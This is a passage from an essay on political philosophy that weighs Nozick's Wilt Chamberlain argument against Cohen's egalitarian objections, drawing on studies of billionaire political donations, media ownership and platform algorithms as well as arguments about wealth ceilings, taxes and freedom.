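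NationofChange's *How 300 billionaires poured $3 billion into the 2024 elections* (2026) reports that Elon Musk alone gave more than $250 million to Donald Trump and committees supporting him, a thousand times what Chamberlain earns in Nozick's story. Krugman, in *Democracy in an Age of Powermaxxing*, puts billionaires' share of campaign spending in 2024 at almost 20%. Billionaires are also 4,000 times more likely than ordinary people to hold political office, according to an Oxfam calculation reported by Fortune (2026), although fame and ambition may account for part of the difference.

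In *Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United*, Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025) looked for evidence that large political donors get something in return. In 2010 the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision and a related ruling allowed individuals to give unlimited amounts to Super PACs, groups that campaign for candidates without formally coordinating with them. The share of campaign money supplied by the top 1% of donors rose from 7.4% before the rulings to 22.7% by 2018. The researchers compared legislators' votes on particular bills with the opinions of survey respondents at different income levels on the same bills. After the rulings, legislators agreed with people in the top three income brackets 2.1 percentage points more often, and with people in the bottom three 4.2 points less often.

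The shift occurred in both parties, and it was more than twice as large on bills about taxes and spending as on other bills. It was also larger among legislators who relied more on the biggest donors. These donors may choose politicians who already agree with them, so the researchers used donors' deaths as a test. A death reduces a politician's funding for reasons unrelated to how the politician votes, and the result held. This is good evidence that campaign money affects votes in Congress. But the highest income bracket in the survey starts at $150,000 a year, so the study shows legislators moving towards well-off people in general, not that any billionaire got the votes he wanted.

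Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) study individual donors more directly in *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence*. They followed the 1,000 largest donors in each of six election cycles for the House of Representatives and recorded 278 deaths among them. When candidates lost a top donor, their chance of winning later elections fell by about 2.8 percentage points on average, and by more in close races. Incumbents who lost a top donor voted more often with their party and worked on fewer subjects. The deaths of people who lived in the same state or had similar economic interests, but had never given to the candidate, had no detectable effect.

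While the donor was alive, about half of the legislators sponsored bills with provisions relevant to a company the donor owned. About three-quarters of these sponsors stopped after the donor died. Some would have moved on to other subjects anyway, so this figure is only suggestive. The effects were stronger for prominent donors, and the size of the donor's own gifts did not explain them. Battaglini and colleagues conclude that a recorded donation is often just the visible part of a relationship in which the donor also brings in other donors, outside groups and useful contacts.

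### Owners of media and platforms

The owner of a television channel can influence what millions of people hear about politics. In *Hosting Media Bias*, Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2024) examined 2.1 million French television and radio shows from 2002 to 2020. In 2015 the billionaire Vincent Bolloré took over a group that owned several channels. The takeover raised the radical right's share of speaking time on those channels by 5.53 percentage points. Its usual share on other channels was 7.6%.

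Bolloré influenced viewers through his power as an employer. For the most part, hosts who stayed changed whom they invited to fit the new editorial line. The chance that a host stayed fell by 15 percentage points from 51%, and most of those who left did not appear again on any channel in the data. Viewers could watch something else, so their complaint is mainly that Bolloré had so much more influence than they did. The hosts' complaint is closer to one of domination, because they had to comply or risk their careers.

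Social media platforms give their owners a less visible kind of influence, because software chooses what each user sees. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users of Musk's platform X to an algorithmic feed or a chronological one. The experiment lasted about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed it. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to find the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. The switch did not measurably change which party they identified with.

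This shows that whoever controls the algorithm can change people's opinions without their noticing, and the owner of a platform can decide who controls it. It does not show that Musk tilted the feed. An earlier study had found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, years before he bought the company. A few owners may also come to control several channels. UC San Diego MacroLab warns that a merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. would put CBS News and CNN under the Ellison family, who also have interests in TikTok and the technology company Oracle.

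### Limiting what money can buy

A libertarian may accept all this evidence and still object to taking anyone's money. If the problem is that wealth buys elections, the state can prevent that without taking the wealth. Robeyns considers an objection of this kind, on which the wrong lies in using a position in one area of life to gain a better position in another, rather than in economic inequality itself. Legal systems already contain barriers between wealth and political power. Law & Liberty's *Campaign-Finance Law, the State of Nature, and the Nirvana Fallacy* points out that laws against bribery would be unconstitutional if spending money on politics were simply protected speech.

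This reply works rather well in the case of employers and owners of scarce things. A law against firing people for their political opinions protects a worker however rich the employer is, and competition law can stop one buyer from acquiring every mill. Neither law requires a limit on the owner's total wealth.

In politics and the media, influence is harder to observe and so harder to regulate. The growth in large donations after *Citizens United* suggests that legal limits had held back some donations. But a limit on donations would miss much of the influence that Battaglini and colleagues describe, which passes through introductions and other people's money. French law already required broadcasters to represent a range of political views. Cagé and colleagues found that the shift on Bolloré's channels was larger when they counted politically active guests who were not politicians, such as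 commentators and intellectuals. They suspect that channels invite such guests to get round the rules. On X, users who switched the algorithm off did not return to their earlier opinions, perhaps because they still followed the accounts it had led them to.

Strict followers of Nozick also have difficulty supporting these barriers. A ban on large donations stops people from giving money to willing recipients, so a libertarian who supports one gives up the unlimited right of transfer that the Chamberlain argument needs.

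### A state with little to sell

Nozick grants in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that inequalities in wealth have often led to inequalities in political power, but he blames this on states that do more than protect people's rights. The rich seek political influence, he argues, because such a state can enrich some people at the expense of others. If it couldn't, they would have little reason to seek influence. A few people would still want power because they enjoy dominating others, but Nozick thinks a minimal state would be the least attractive target for them too, especially with "a reasonably alert citizenry". He calls it a poor strategy to enlarge the state to protect it from the rich, since this gives them more to gain by controlling it.

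The bills that helped donors' companies fit this diagnosis, because legislators cannot hand out favours that the state has no power to grant. The votes on taxes and spending fit it less well. Richer Americans tend to hold conservative views on these subjects, so many of them want the state to take less from them. Nozick would call that self-defence, but someone who thinks the taxes are just would call it the capture of democracy by people who owe those taxes. His reply therefore persuades only readers who already agree with him about which taxes are legitimate.

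Even a minimal state would make decisions worth buying. It would run the courts and the police, settle disputed titles to land, and decide how much pollution counts as a violation of other people's rights. A mine owner facing a $500 million claim from people downstream would have a strong incentive to influence who appointed the judges.

Shrinking the state also does nothing about the power that rich people hold outside it. The mill owner would keep his power over the valley, and his workers would have no labour law to protect them. The alert citizens Nozick relies on would still need to find out what their officials were doing, and a minimal state would not stop a few people from buying most of the news outlets.

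### The power of officials

Other libertarians reply that any institution strong enough to control billionaires will be more dangerous than they are. On this view, ten rich rivals are much less dangerous than a state that owns every mill and television channel, because a worker dismissed from one state mill for her opinions could not get a job at another or complain on television. Nozick comes close to this point in a note, where he remarks that Marxists might not have expected public ownership to create a classless society if they had concentrated on who actually controls resources.

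This is a strong objection to state ownership and a weaker one to taxation. Suppose the state takes $1 billion from one person and pays $1,000 to each of a million people. Officials do not control the money afterwards, and the recipients are more independent than before. The state does need a tax office with the power to inspect people's accounts, and a government could misuse that power against its opponents. This risk is a reason for general rules and independent courts, which a minimal state would also need for its police.

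Nozick doubts, however, that majorities will redistribute in the way egalitarians hope. In his model, the poorest 49% of voters want to join with the middle 2% to take $100 billion from the richest 49%. If the poor insist on keeping $60 billion, they can offer the middle group only $40 billion. The rich can offer the middle group $41 billion and still save $59 billion. In practice the middle group would be larger, because nobody can aim a policy at exactly 2% of voters. Nozick uses the model to explain why redistribution so often benefits the middle class. This is a problem for people who want to tax the rich to help the poor. It matters less to Cohen's argument, since breaking up a fortune reduces its owner's power even if the middle class gets all the money.

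### A ceiling, a tax or a narrower range

Robeyns defends limitarianism, the view that nobody may have more resources than they need to flourish fully. Her argument from democracy is that anything above that amount, which she calls surplus money, undermines political equality. She does not claim that being rich is bad in itself, and in *Why Limitarianism?* she limits the view to the actual world and the possible worlds closest to it.

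The power argument supports a limit on wealth, but it gives no reason to set the limit at the point where more wealth no longer helps a person flourish, since someone slightly above that point has hardly any power over others. *A Neo-Republican Argument for Limitarianism* treats freedom as the absence of domination, and sets the limit where wealth gives people disproportionate opportunities for political influence. *Perché limitare l’eccessiva ricchezza individuale?* argues that the limit should depend on what other people have. This seems right if power is the concern. Someone with $10 million has 100 times the median wealth in a society where the median is $100,000, but only 10 times in one where it is $1 million, and can outspend the neighbours much more easily in the first society.

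A ceiling on wealth would not remove every large donor, so a country with one would still need limits on donations. After *Citizens United*, the top 0.1% of donors in the study by Babenko and colleagues gave an average of about $611,000 per election cycle. Someone with $10 million could give that much and keep 94% of the fortune, but could not give $250 million. A thousand people with $10 million each could pool their money, but they would first have to agree, and any of them could withdraw.

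Critics have objected that a ceiling on wealth puts an excessive and inefficient burden on the rich for the sake of political equality. Timmer (2018), in *Defending the Democratic Argument for Limitarianism*, replies that limitarian policies are a good means to that end. The burden would be hard to justify if donation limits and media rules worked by themselves, but the evidence suggests that they work only in part. One drawback of a ceiling is that the founder of a successful company might have to sell the controlling share to people who would run it less well.

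*The Expressive Injustice of Being Rich* describes another objection, that limitarianism is redundant because other principles of distribution can achieve the same results. A defender of the power argument can accept this, since a ceiling on wealth is only a means of limiting power, and a steep enough tax could replace it. Suppose a fortune is 1,000 times as large as a poorer household's savings, and that the fortune grows by 8% a year and the savings by 4%. A World Inequality Lab report finds that the wealth of people with over $100 million has grown by roughly 8% a year since the 1990s, and it implies a rate a little above 4% for the poorer half of the population. The table shows the effect of an annual tax on the fortune.

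| Annual tax on the fortune | Size of the fortune after 50 years, compared with the household's savings |
|---|---|
| None | 6,600 times |
| 2% | 2,400 times |
| 4% | 860 times |

On these figures, a tax of about 3.7% would keep the ratio steady. The 4% tax reduces it so slowly that anyone with too much power today would keep most of it for decades, whereas a ceiling would take effect at once. The purpose of the tax also affects its design. The World Inequality Lab estimates that a minimum tax on the very rich could raise between 0.45% and 1.11% of the world's annual income. Wanting that revenue gives a government a reason to preserve great fortunes, but if its concern is power, it should welcome the fall in revenue as the fortunes shrink.

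None of these remedies requires equality. If nobody had more than 50 times the median wealth, workers had savings and several possible employers, and the law limited donations, some people could live far more comfortably than others without having much power over them. Raising the lowest shares may reduce domination as much as lowering the highest. Equal shares would also not be enough to prevent domination, since a police chief or the manager of a large pension fund can have great power with only average wealth.

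Chamberlain's $250,000 would probably fall below any ceiling on wealth meant to limit power over other people, so the power argument does not show that D2 is unjust after one season. But it counts against Nozick's conclusion that justice sets no limit to holdings, because enough seasons, investments and inheritances will eventually take someone over the ceiling. The state would then have to interfere with a few very rich people, but not with the million fans who buy tickets.

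## People who did not take part in the payments

A fortune can also harm people its owner has no power over. Nozick denies that the payments to Chamberlain give such people grounds to complain of injustice. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he writes that after someone pays Chamberlain, third parties still have their legitimate shares, because "their shares are not changed". For example, a man who dislikes basketball and had $100 before the season still has $100 after it.

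Cohen replies that someone who took no part in the payments keeps his dollars but may lose part of his effective share, which is what he can do with them. That share depends on how much other people have and how evenly it is spread among them. A buyer of something scarce is often better placed when no rival has an especially large sum to spend.

Suppose a farmer from outside a small town is selling a plot of land beside a lake. The town has ten adults with $100 each, and each would spend all of it on the plot. The farmer sells to the highest bidder and draws lots to break ties. One of the ten is Chamberlain, eight are his fans, and the last has no interest in basketball. Before the sale, each fan pays Chamberlain $50 for a season of games.

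| | Money before the payments | Chance of the plot | Money after the payments | Chance of the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamberlain | $100 | 1 in 10 | $500 | Certain |
| Each fan | $100 | 1 in 10 | $50 | None |
| The non-fan | $100 | 1 in 10 | $100 | None |

Chamberlain bids $101 and gets the land. The fans also lose their chance to get it, but they saw the games and could have kept their money. The non-fan loses the same chance without having agreed to anything or received anything in return.

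John Q (2016), in *Locke + Nozick = Locke*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, complains that trade between two people may make others worse off and that Nozick does not address this. Nozick does address it, first in a footnote, where he grants that a transfer might change a third party's options, and then at more length in his next chapter. He adds in the footnote that the problem would not arise if people could transfer happiness, since a gift of happiness would leave third parties as happy as before. This is true, but the fans pay Chamberlain in money, which people mostly want for what it will buy.

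Nozick also says there that he cannot understand how a third party's envy could support a claim of justice. An egalitarian can agree. The non-fan would mind losing the plot even if he never learned who had bought it or how rich the buyer was.

### When a rich buyer does harm

The payments do not always hurt the non-fan. Suppose the farmer auctions two plots together and nobody wants more than one. While everyone has $100, each person has a one-in-five chance of getting a plot. After the payments, the eight fans have only $50 each, so Chamberlain and the non-fan can each get a plot for slightly more than $50. The non-fan is better off because his rivals have become poorer. But if Chamberlain wants both plots, perhaps as an investment, he can bid $101 for each, and the non-fan gets neither.

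The effect also depends on what people would otherwise have done with the money. Suppose the farmer divides 1,000 square metres of land among the buyers in proportion to what they spend. If everyone in the town spends all their money on land, the payments make no difference to the non-fan, since the total spent on land stays at $1,000 and his $100 still buys a tenth of the land. Now suppose that people first buy $80 worth of food and spend the rest on land, and that the price of food stays the same because farmers grow less when people buy less.

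| | Total spent on land | Price per square metre | The non-fan's land |
|---|---|---|---|
| All money goes on land, before the payments | $1,000 | $1.00 | 100 m² |
| All money goes on land, after the payments | $1,000 | $1.00 | 100 m² |
| Food comes first, before the payments | $200 | $0.20 | 100 m² |
| Food comes first, after the payments | $440 | $0.44 | 45 m² |

In the last row the fans have only $50 each and spend it all on food, while Chamberlain has $420 left for land. The non-fan still spends $20 on land but gets less than half as much as before.

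A fortune therefore harms third parties most when its owner spends it on things in fixed supply and the people who paid him would have bought things that farmers and factories can produce more of. If Chamberlain spent his money on shoes, shoemakers would make more of them and the non-fan would hardly notice. Nozick's claim that third parties' shares do not change is thus false of their effective shares in many cases, but how much they lose depends on facts his story leaves out.

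### What the fans could have done separately

In a footnote, Nozick answers the worry about third parties by asking what would follow if the people who made the transfer had used their holdings independently in the same way. He seems to mean that if other people had spent their money on the land themselves instead of paying Chamberlain, the non-fan could still have lost it. The non-fan would have had no claim against them, so it is hard to see how he can have one against Chamberlain.

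Cohen has two rejoinders. The first is that people with small, separate holdings usually could not, or would not, have produced the same effect. In the single-plot example they could not, because no fan had more than $100, so none could do more than match the non-fan's bid. In the divided-land example, the fans could have done it by each spending $50 on food and $50 on land. The total spent on land would then have been the same $440, and the non-fan would have got the same 45 square metres. But the fans would not have done this, because they preferred more food and less land.

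Cohen also replies that if people holding the money separately would have had the same effect as one person with a large fortune, the objection applies to them too, because it is an objection to that effect. If two fans pool their money, bid $200 for the single plot and build a clubhouse, the non-fan loses his chance, just as he would if Chamberlain had bought it.

This is persuasive for the syndicate but goes too far as a general rule. Suppose all eight fans take up gardening and each spends $50 on land without pooling their money. Nobody is richer than anyone else, and the non-fan gets less land only because his neighbours want it more than before. If that were unjust, an equal distribution of money could become unjust whenever people's tastes changed. Egalitarians do better to limit the complaint to losses that come from some people having more to spend or acting together as if they were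 one rich buyer.

### People not yet born

Cohen counts people not yet born among the third parties. Nozick says that each third party already has a legitimate share under D1, but someone born twenty years after the season had none. The claim that third parties keep what they had therefore does not establish what this person is due.

Suppose the farmer has withdrawn his land from sale, and the ten townspeople each die and leave everything to one child. One child starts with $500, one with $100 and eight with $50. A fan may have thought half her money was a fair price for a season of basketball, but her daughter, who never saw a game, starts life with a tenth of what Chamberlain's son has.

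A libertarian can reply that children have no right to an inheritance. The fan could have spent all her money on candy bars, and her daughter could not have demanded it back from the shop. This is a good answer if the daughter's complaint is that her mother left her too little. But the daughter also has to compete with a boy who has ten times as much. If all ten parents had spent $50 on candy bars, every child would have started with $50, and each would have had an equal chance of buying any plot that came up for sale.

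The payments may also affect who is born. If two fans meet at a game and have a child, the child cannot easily say that the payments made her worse off, since without them she would not have existed. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It is a real difficulty for anyone who objects that the payments reduced the shares of future people. It does not affect an egalitarian who thinks every child should have an equal start, because that view compares the child with others of her generation, not with how she would have fared without the payments.

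Later generations may also gain from private wealth. *Wilt Chamberlain Redux* (Rodgers and Rodgers 2017), a defence of Nozick, lists his considerations in favour of private property, one of which is that it encourages people to save resources for future markets. For example, an owner who expects timber to be expensive in thirty years has a reason to leave trees standing, and people who are now children will be able to buy the wood. But owners would still have this reason if the state taxed large inheritances moderately, at least if they could sell the forest or expected to be alive when the price rose. And the benefit goes to people who can afford the timber, who may not include the fan's daughter.

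### Z and the two farmers

Nozick discusses other people's options at greater length when he writes about voluntary exchange. He imagines twenty-six women, A to Z, and twenty-six men, A′ to Z′, who all want to marry. The men all rank the women in order from A to Z, and the women all rank the men from A′ to Z′. A and A′ marry, so B and B′, who can no longer have their first choices, marry each other. This continues down to Z and Z′, who can only marry each other or stay single, although each would have preferred any of twenty-five other people. Nozick says that Z and Z′ still marry voluntarily, because the people whose choices narrowed their options had a right to make those choices.

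Nozick then applies the same reasoning to a worker, also called Z, who must work for an owner of capital or starve. Z's choice to work is voluntary if A to Y each acted voluntarily and within their rights. He thinks limits set by nature do not make a choice involuntary either, since a person may voluntarily walk somewhere he would rather fly unaided.

The non-fan could end up in Z's position. If Chamberlain now owns the lakeside plot, and it was the only place the non-fan could have grown his food, the non-fan may have to work for Chamberlain. The fans paid with their own money and Chamberlain bid with his, so on Nozick's account the non-fan takes the job voluntarily.

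Cohen tests this account with two farmers who fence their land. One farmer, Fred, puts up a fence that nobody can get over, although a villager, Victor, has a right of way across his land. Nozick would agree that Fred forces Victor to use another route, because Fred had no right to block the path. The other farmer, Giles, has kindly let another villager, William, cross his land, and then fences it for good reasons. By Nozick's test, nobody forces William to use another route. But William has to make a detour just as Victor does, and for the same reason. Cohen concludes that William is no less forced to change his route than Victor is.

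Cohen seems right about this. Ordinarily we decide whether someone had to do something by looking at their alternatives, and only then ask whether anyone wronged them. Nozick's account reverses that order. Also, if people count as unfree only when someone violates their rights, it is circular to defend property rights on the ground that they protect freedom.

Nozick could give up the claim that Z works voluntarily and say that Z, like William, is forced but not wronged. William would probably accept this, since Giles had only been doing him a favour. Z has more reason to object. Saying that nobody wronged him assumes that other people may own everything he could live on, and an egalitarian may treat his situation as evidence that nobody has a right that strong. The marriage example makes this assumption easy to overlook, because hardly anyone disputes the right to refuse a proposal. Far fewer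 people think that an owner may keep a starving man off unused land. Nozick himself limits owners' rights in some cases, such as that of the last waterhole in the desert.

### Whether side effects count

A follower of Nozick may answer that the non-fan's loss is regrettable but does not affect whether Chamberlain's holdings are just. In *Self-ownership, Marxism, and Egalitarianism*, Mack (2002) defends a libertarian view on which people own themselves and can become entitled to very unequal holdings by exercising that ownership. Rodgers and Rodgers quote his version of the challenge to egalitarians to explain how D2 became unjust. According to Mack, an egalitarian who finds fault with the payments themselves has abandoned the idea that justice depends only on the pattern. The only other explanation he allows is that D2 fits the pattern badly.

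Barnes (2016), in *Wilt Chamberlain Redux?*, thinks that Mack overlooks the consequences of the distribution. Chamberlain's fortune alone may not harm anyone much, but many such series of payments over the years could produce extreme inequality, which would cause other harms. On this view D2 becomes unjust because of its effects on people, not simply because it departs from D1, and it can be unjust even if no one acted badly.

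Mack asked what reason there was to think the side effects of large fortunes would be bad on balance. Barnes replies that this is a question of fact and that Mack has offered no evidence for his side. Barnes concludes more generally that arguments without empirical evidence can seldom settle political disputes of this kind.

Rodgers and Rodgers answer that neither Nozick nor Mack ignores consequences. Nozick has his Lockean proviso, and Mack proposes a "self-ownership proviso", which forbids people to use their holdings in ways that severely nullify another person's capacity to apply his or her talents and energies to the world, even without touching that person. It does not require that any land be left for newcomers to claim. Mack's example is Hong Kong, where nobody can acquire unowned land but people's opportunities to use their abilities have increased dramatically. Rodgers and Rodgers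 add that an earlier article by Mack, which Barnes does not discuss, cites as evidence two economic histories that link the growth of Western prosperity to private property and economic freedom.

They are right that Barnes missed this material, and they say they are not trying to settle the factual question. But they also concede much of what Barnes wanted by accepting that effects on third parties can make a use of property unjust even when nobody has used force or fraud. They and Barnes still disagree about how bad those effects must be. Losing a lakeside plot does not come close to violating Mack's proviso, since the non-fan can still work and trade. Z might have a complaint under the proviso if no owner would hire him, but not if the only job on offer is a poor one.

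Economic history is also weak evidence on the question that divides egalitarians from Nozick. It can show that people live better where property is secure, but a country that taxes large fortunes moderately also has secure property and busy markets. To show that the non-fan would lose from such a tax, a libertarian would need to compare market societies that differ mainly in how heavily they tax the rich.

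Mack's question about the balance of side effects raises another difficulty. Suppose Chamberlain's wealth benefits most people in the town and harms the non-fan. A follower of Nozick cannot easily tell the non-fan that other people's gains outweigh his loss, because Nozick rejected utilitarianism for reasoning that way. The better libertarian reply is that Chamberlain took nothing the non-fan was entitled to. That may be correct, but it does not depend on the side effects being good overall.

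### Third parties under a pattern

Libertarians can reply that enforcing a pattern also makes people bear the effects of choices they had no part in. Mack gives the example of people who save while their neighbours spend freely. Suppose the ten townspeople have $100 each, and five of them spend $60 each on a holiday. The town now has $700, so restoring equality would leave each person with $70. The five who stayed at home would each lose $30 because the others went on holiday.

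Rodgers and Rodgers conclude that only entitlement theorists can genuinely promise people that what they justly own will stay theirs whatever others do. Mack thinks that under a patterned theory people can never be sure what their just income is, because the authorities may reclassify part of it as unjust when circumstances change. Barnes replies that libertarians cannot make exact promises either, since nobody knows what goods will be worth on the market next year.

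The disagreement is partly about which kind of security matters more. Under the entitlement theory, the non-fan is sure to keep his $100, though it may buy less than it used to. Strict equality ensures that nobody can outspend him, but he may lose part of the $100 when his neighbours take a holiday. An egalitarian can avoid much of this insecurity by taxing only large receipts at rates announced in advance, since the savers would then owe nothing. Rodgers and Rodgers accept that people can plan under taxes that do not aim to preserve a particular distribution. Their point is therefore a strong objection to a state that keeps restoring equal shares, but a much weaker one to a state that limits large fortunes.

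### Ordinary competition

If every fall in someone's effective share were unjust, hardly anyone could justly buy anything scarce. Suppose the fans never pay Chamberlain, everyone bids $100 for the single plot, and the non-fan wins the draw. His purchase leaves nine people without the land they wanted. If Chamberlain's purchase were unjust merely because others lost their chance to buy the plot, the non-fan's would be unjust too.

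Most people distinguish losing business to a competitor from having a window smashed. If a new bakery opens across the street and lowers the price of bread from $3 to $2, an older bakery that sells 100 loaves a day loses $100 a day. The newcomer has violated no right, although the loss may be larger than the cost of a broken window. Economists call an effect that reaches third parties only through prices a pecuniary externality. They usually treat it differently from damage such as pollution, because one person's loss from a price change is another person's gain. In this case, the older bakery's customers save the $100 a day that it loses.

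That reasoning shows that the price change wastes nothing, but an egalitarian can still ask who gained and who lost. When Chamberlain's spending raises the price of the divided land from 20 cents to 44, the farmer receives $440 instead of $200 and the non-fan gets 55 square metres less. If the farmer was already rich, the higher price adds to the inequality that the payments created.

Libertarians disregard price effects for a different reason. They hold that nobody has a right to a particular price. In an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Mack explains that on the entitlement theory we judge each holding separately. To decide whether Jones has a right to her car, we ask how she got it, not whether her neighbours have equally nice cars. Likewise, the non-fan has a just claim to his $100 and Chamberlain has a just claim to his $500, and no further question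 arises about the two sums together.

This describes fairly well how a court decides who owns a car, but it is less obviously the right way to decide what a just share includes. A raffle ticket gives a smaller chance of winning when the organisers sell more tickets, even though the ticket itself stays the same. Someone who bought one of the first ten tickets can complain about the sale of ninety more only if the organisers had promised to stop at ten. Similarly, an egalitarian may have chosen equal shares under D1 because they give everyone a similar chance of getting scarce things. If so, the non-fan's share has changed in the respect that made equality worth choosing, although he has as many dollars as before.

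This still gives the non-fan no right to stop the fans from buying tickets, and an egalitarian need not say that it does. The non-fan could have a claim to compensation instead. In the example of the divided land, suppose the state takes a third of Chamberlain's $400 and shares it equally among all ten people, so that each gets about $13. The non-fan then has $33 to spend on land, and because Chamberlain has less to spend, the price falls to 33 cents. The non-fan can again buy 100 square metres, as he could before the payments.

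A tax works less well for the single plot. Even if the state took 90% of Chamberlain's receipts and shared out the money in the same way, he would have $176 and the non-fan $136, so Chamberlain would still win the auction. The non-fan would have $36 in compensation but no chance of getting the land. The farmer or the town could restore his one-in-ten chance by drawing lots for the plot, regardless of what people were willing to pay, much as some American states do with hunting permits. This would leave Chamberlain's fortune alone but restrict what he can buy with it.

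The tax of one third fully makes up for the non-fan's loss of land, but it leaves Chamberlain with $380, enough to buy the other 900 square metres. The eight fans have about $63 each, spend it all on food and get no land. Compensating third parties for what they lose through the payments can therefore leave a great deal of inequality, and an egalitarian who objects to that inequality will need another reason.

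## How property rules also restrict liberty

Nozick says that a society can maintain a pattern of distribution only by continually interfering with what people do. This suggests that a society with private property and no such pattern leaves people alone, but Cohen denies that it does. Suppose a man with nowhere to live pitches a tent in someone else's large garden. The owner tells him to go, he stays, and the police remove him. The state has stopped him from sleeping where he wanted, much as it stops Chamberlain from keeping money when it taxes him.

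The police seldom have to enforce property rules, but only because most people know not to break them. Cohen, in *Freedom and Money*, counts people as less free to do something if others would stop them when they tried, even if they never try. By that test, trespass law restricts people even when nobody tries to trespass, and a tax restricts the many people who pay it without a visit from an official. Property rules therefore interfere with people as continually as enforcing a patterned distribution does, although people who have grown up with these rules rarely notice.

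Some libertarians would say that the owner only prevents the camper from starting something, whereas interference means disrupting what a person is already doing. Jan Narveson gives interference special importance, and Cohen (1998), in *Once more into the breach of self-ownership*, replies that nobody can properly separate it from prevention, conceptually or morally. The distinction makes little difference to the camper, who has to sleep somewhere else whether the police arrive before or after he starts pitching his tent. It would not protect Chamberlain from taxation either, since the state could withhold the tax before the money reached him and so interfere with nothing he had begun.

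### The traveller without a fare

In Cohen's next case, a woman wants to visit her sister in Bristol but can't afford the train. Many people would say that she is free to go, since no law forbids it, and that she merely lacks the means. Cohen sets out the reasoning behind this as an argument:

1. Interference by other people reduces freedom, but a lack of means does not.
2. To lack money is to lack means, not to face interference.
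3. So poverty does not reduce freedom.
4. The primary task of government is to protect freedom.
5. So the relief of poverty is not part of that primary task.

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin wanted governments to relieve poverty and rejected the argument's conclusion. But he accepted step 3, holding that a man too poor to use his legal rights still has the liberty they confer. Rawls similarly held that poverty lowers the worth of a person's liberty but leaves the liberty itself intact. Critics on the left usually attack step 1 by asking how anyone can be free to do what she is unable to do.

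Cohen attacks step 2 instead, which lets him keep the libertarian's own idea of freedom as the absence of interference. The woman is able to travel, since she could walk to the station and ride the train to Bristol if nobody stopped her. But without a ticket, the staff will turn her back at the barrier or put her off the train. Cohen asks readers to imagine an economy without money, in which the state issues people with tickets that list what they may do. If "trip to Bristol" is missing from her ticket and guards turn her back, she is clearly unfree to go. Money is a licence of the same kind, except that the holder can choose among many uses for it.

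Jacobin's *A Lack of Money Means a Lack of Freedom* (2023) compares a traveller who can't afford to fly to Glasgow with one who has bought a ticket but is on the United States government's No Fly List. The second traveller may have the worse grievance, because the government has singled her out and she can't pay to get past the guard. But someone will stop either of them if she tries to board.

The argument does not cover everything poor people go without. If the railway closed the Bristol line because too few passengers could pay, there would be no train for anyone to stop the woman from boarding. Anyone who says the closure makes her less free has to dispute step 1 after all. But the argument does cover most goods sold in shops, because they are already on the shelf and a guard will stop a shopper who tries to leave without paying.

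### The sailors and the fans

A libertarian may answer that property rules treat everyone alike, since nobody, rich or poor, may ride without a ticket. Cohen uses a case of shipwrecked sailors to show that people's freedom depends on who owns what as well as on the rules. In a two-person version, a cook and a carpenter reach an island with one knife and one net. The table shows what the carpenter can use without the cook stopping him.

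| | The carpenter owns the net and the cook owns the knife | The cook owns both |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use another's things without permission | The net | Nothing |
| Anyone may use what its owner is not using | The net, and the knife when it is idle | Either, when it is idle |

In the top row, the same rule applies to both sailors in both columns, but the carpenter can fish in only one column. So a rule that applies equally to everyone may not leave them equally free.

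The property rules in Nozick's example are the same in D1 and D2. But by the end of the season Chamberlain has gained the freedom to use $250,000, and each fan has given up the freedom to use 25 cents. The fans chose this exchange, so they can hardly complain of the loss, but D2 still distributes freedom differently, as well as money.

Without a tax, the fans can either watch Chamberlain and help to make him very rich, or do neither. A tax lets them watch him and still live in a society that has no such fortune, but it removes the option of enriching him free of tax. This is part of what Cohen means when he says that patterns preserve liberty.

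Taxing Chamberlain and refunding his fans restricts his freedom but relaxes a restriction on theirs. This is true even if, as a libertarian could object, liberty concerns only what a person may do and not what sort of society she lives in. In the earlier example, Chamberlain keeps the $50,000 for which he would have played, and the state returns 20 cents to each fan. With that money, a fan can leave a shop with something the shopkeeper would otherwise have taken back. Chamberlain loses the use of $200,000, and the state will stop him if he tries to spend it.

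### Two definitions of freedom

Libertarians often feel that Cohen has cheated here. The man in the tent had no right to be in the garden, so to them it seems odd to say that he lost any freedom when he had to leave. They are using the rights-based definition of freedom, on which people become less free only when someone stops them from doing what they have a right to do. Cohen is using the neutral definition, on which any interference with what a person wants to do reduces their freedom, justified or not.

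If a libertarian adopts the neutral definition, the tax reduces Chamberlain's freedom, and this may be a reason against it. But by the same definition, the police reduce the camper's freedom and the railway reduces the traveller's. Both systems restrict people, so a libertarian who says that people are freer under Nozick's system has to show that its restrictions are fewer or less serious.

If the libertarian adopts the rights-based definition, removing the camper no longer restricts his liberty, because he had no right to the garden. The tax on Chamberlain restricts his liberty only if he had a right to the money free of tax. Nagel and other egalitarians say that he did not, because the fans held their shares under D1 on terms that included taxation. To answer them, the libertarian must show that Chamberlain had this right. But the right would already be a reason not to tax him, so the libertarian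 would no longer need to appeal to liberty.

| | Neutral definition | Rights-based, if Chamberlain fully owns his receipts | Rights-based, if his receipts are liable to tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police remove the camper | Less freedom | No loss of freedom | No loss of freedom |
| The state taxes Chamberlain | Less freedom | Less freedom | No loss of freedom |

The middle column is the only one in which taxes restrict liberty and property does not, which is the result Nozick's admirers usually want. To get it, they have to assume what egalitarians deny. They can easily do this without noticing if they judge the tax by what it stops Chamberlain from doing but the garden by who has a right to it.

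The rights-based definition is also circular when combined with Nozick's account of justice. A distribution such as D2 is supposed to be just because people reached it voluntarily. In Nozick's example of the worker Z, people act voluntarily as long as others who limited their options acted within their rights. On the entitlement theory, whether those others did so depends on whether they held their property justly. The argument therefore gives no reason to accept that the holdings are just to someone who doubts it, because it assumes that they are.

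The charge of circularity applies to only some steps of the Chamberlain argument. The fans pay voluntarily on any definition, since nobody threatens them and they could stay at home. An egalitarian who has granted them full ownership of their quarters cannot rebut this step by calling it circular. The charge does apply when a libertarian argues from the value of liberty to strong property rights. It also applies after many seasons, when some people have nothing left to sell but their work and the libertarian still describes everything they do as voluntary.

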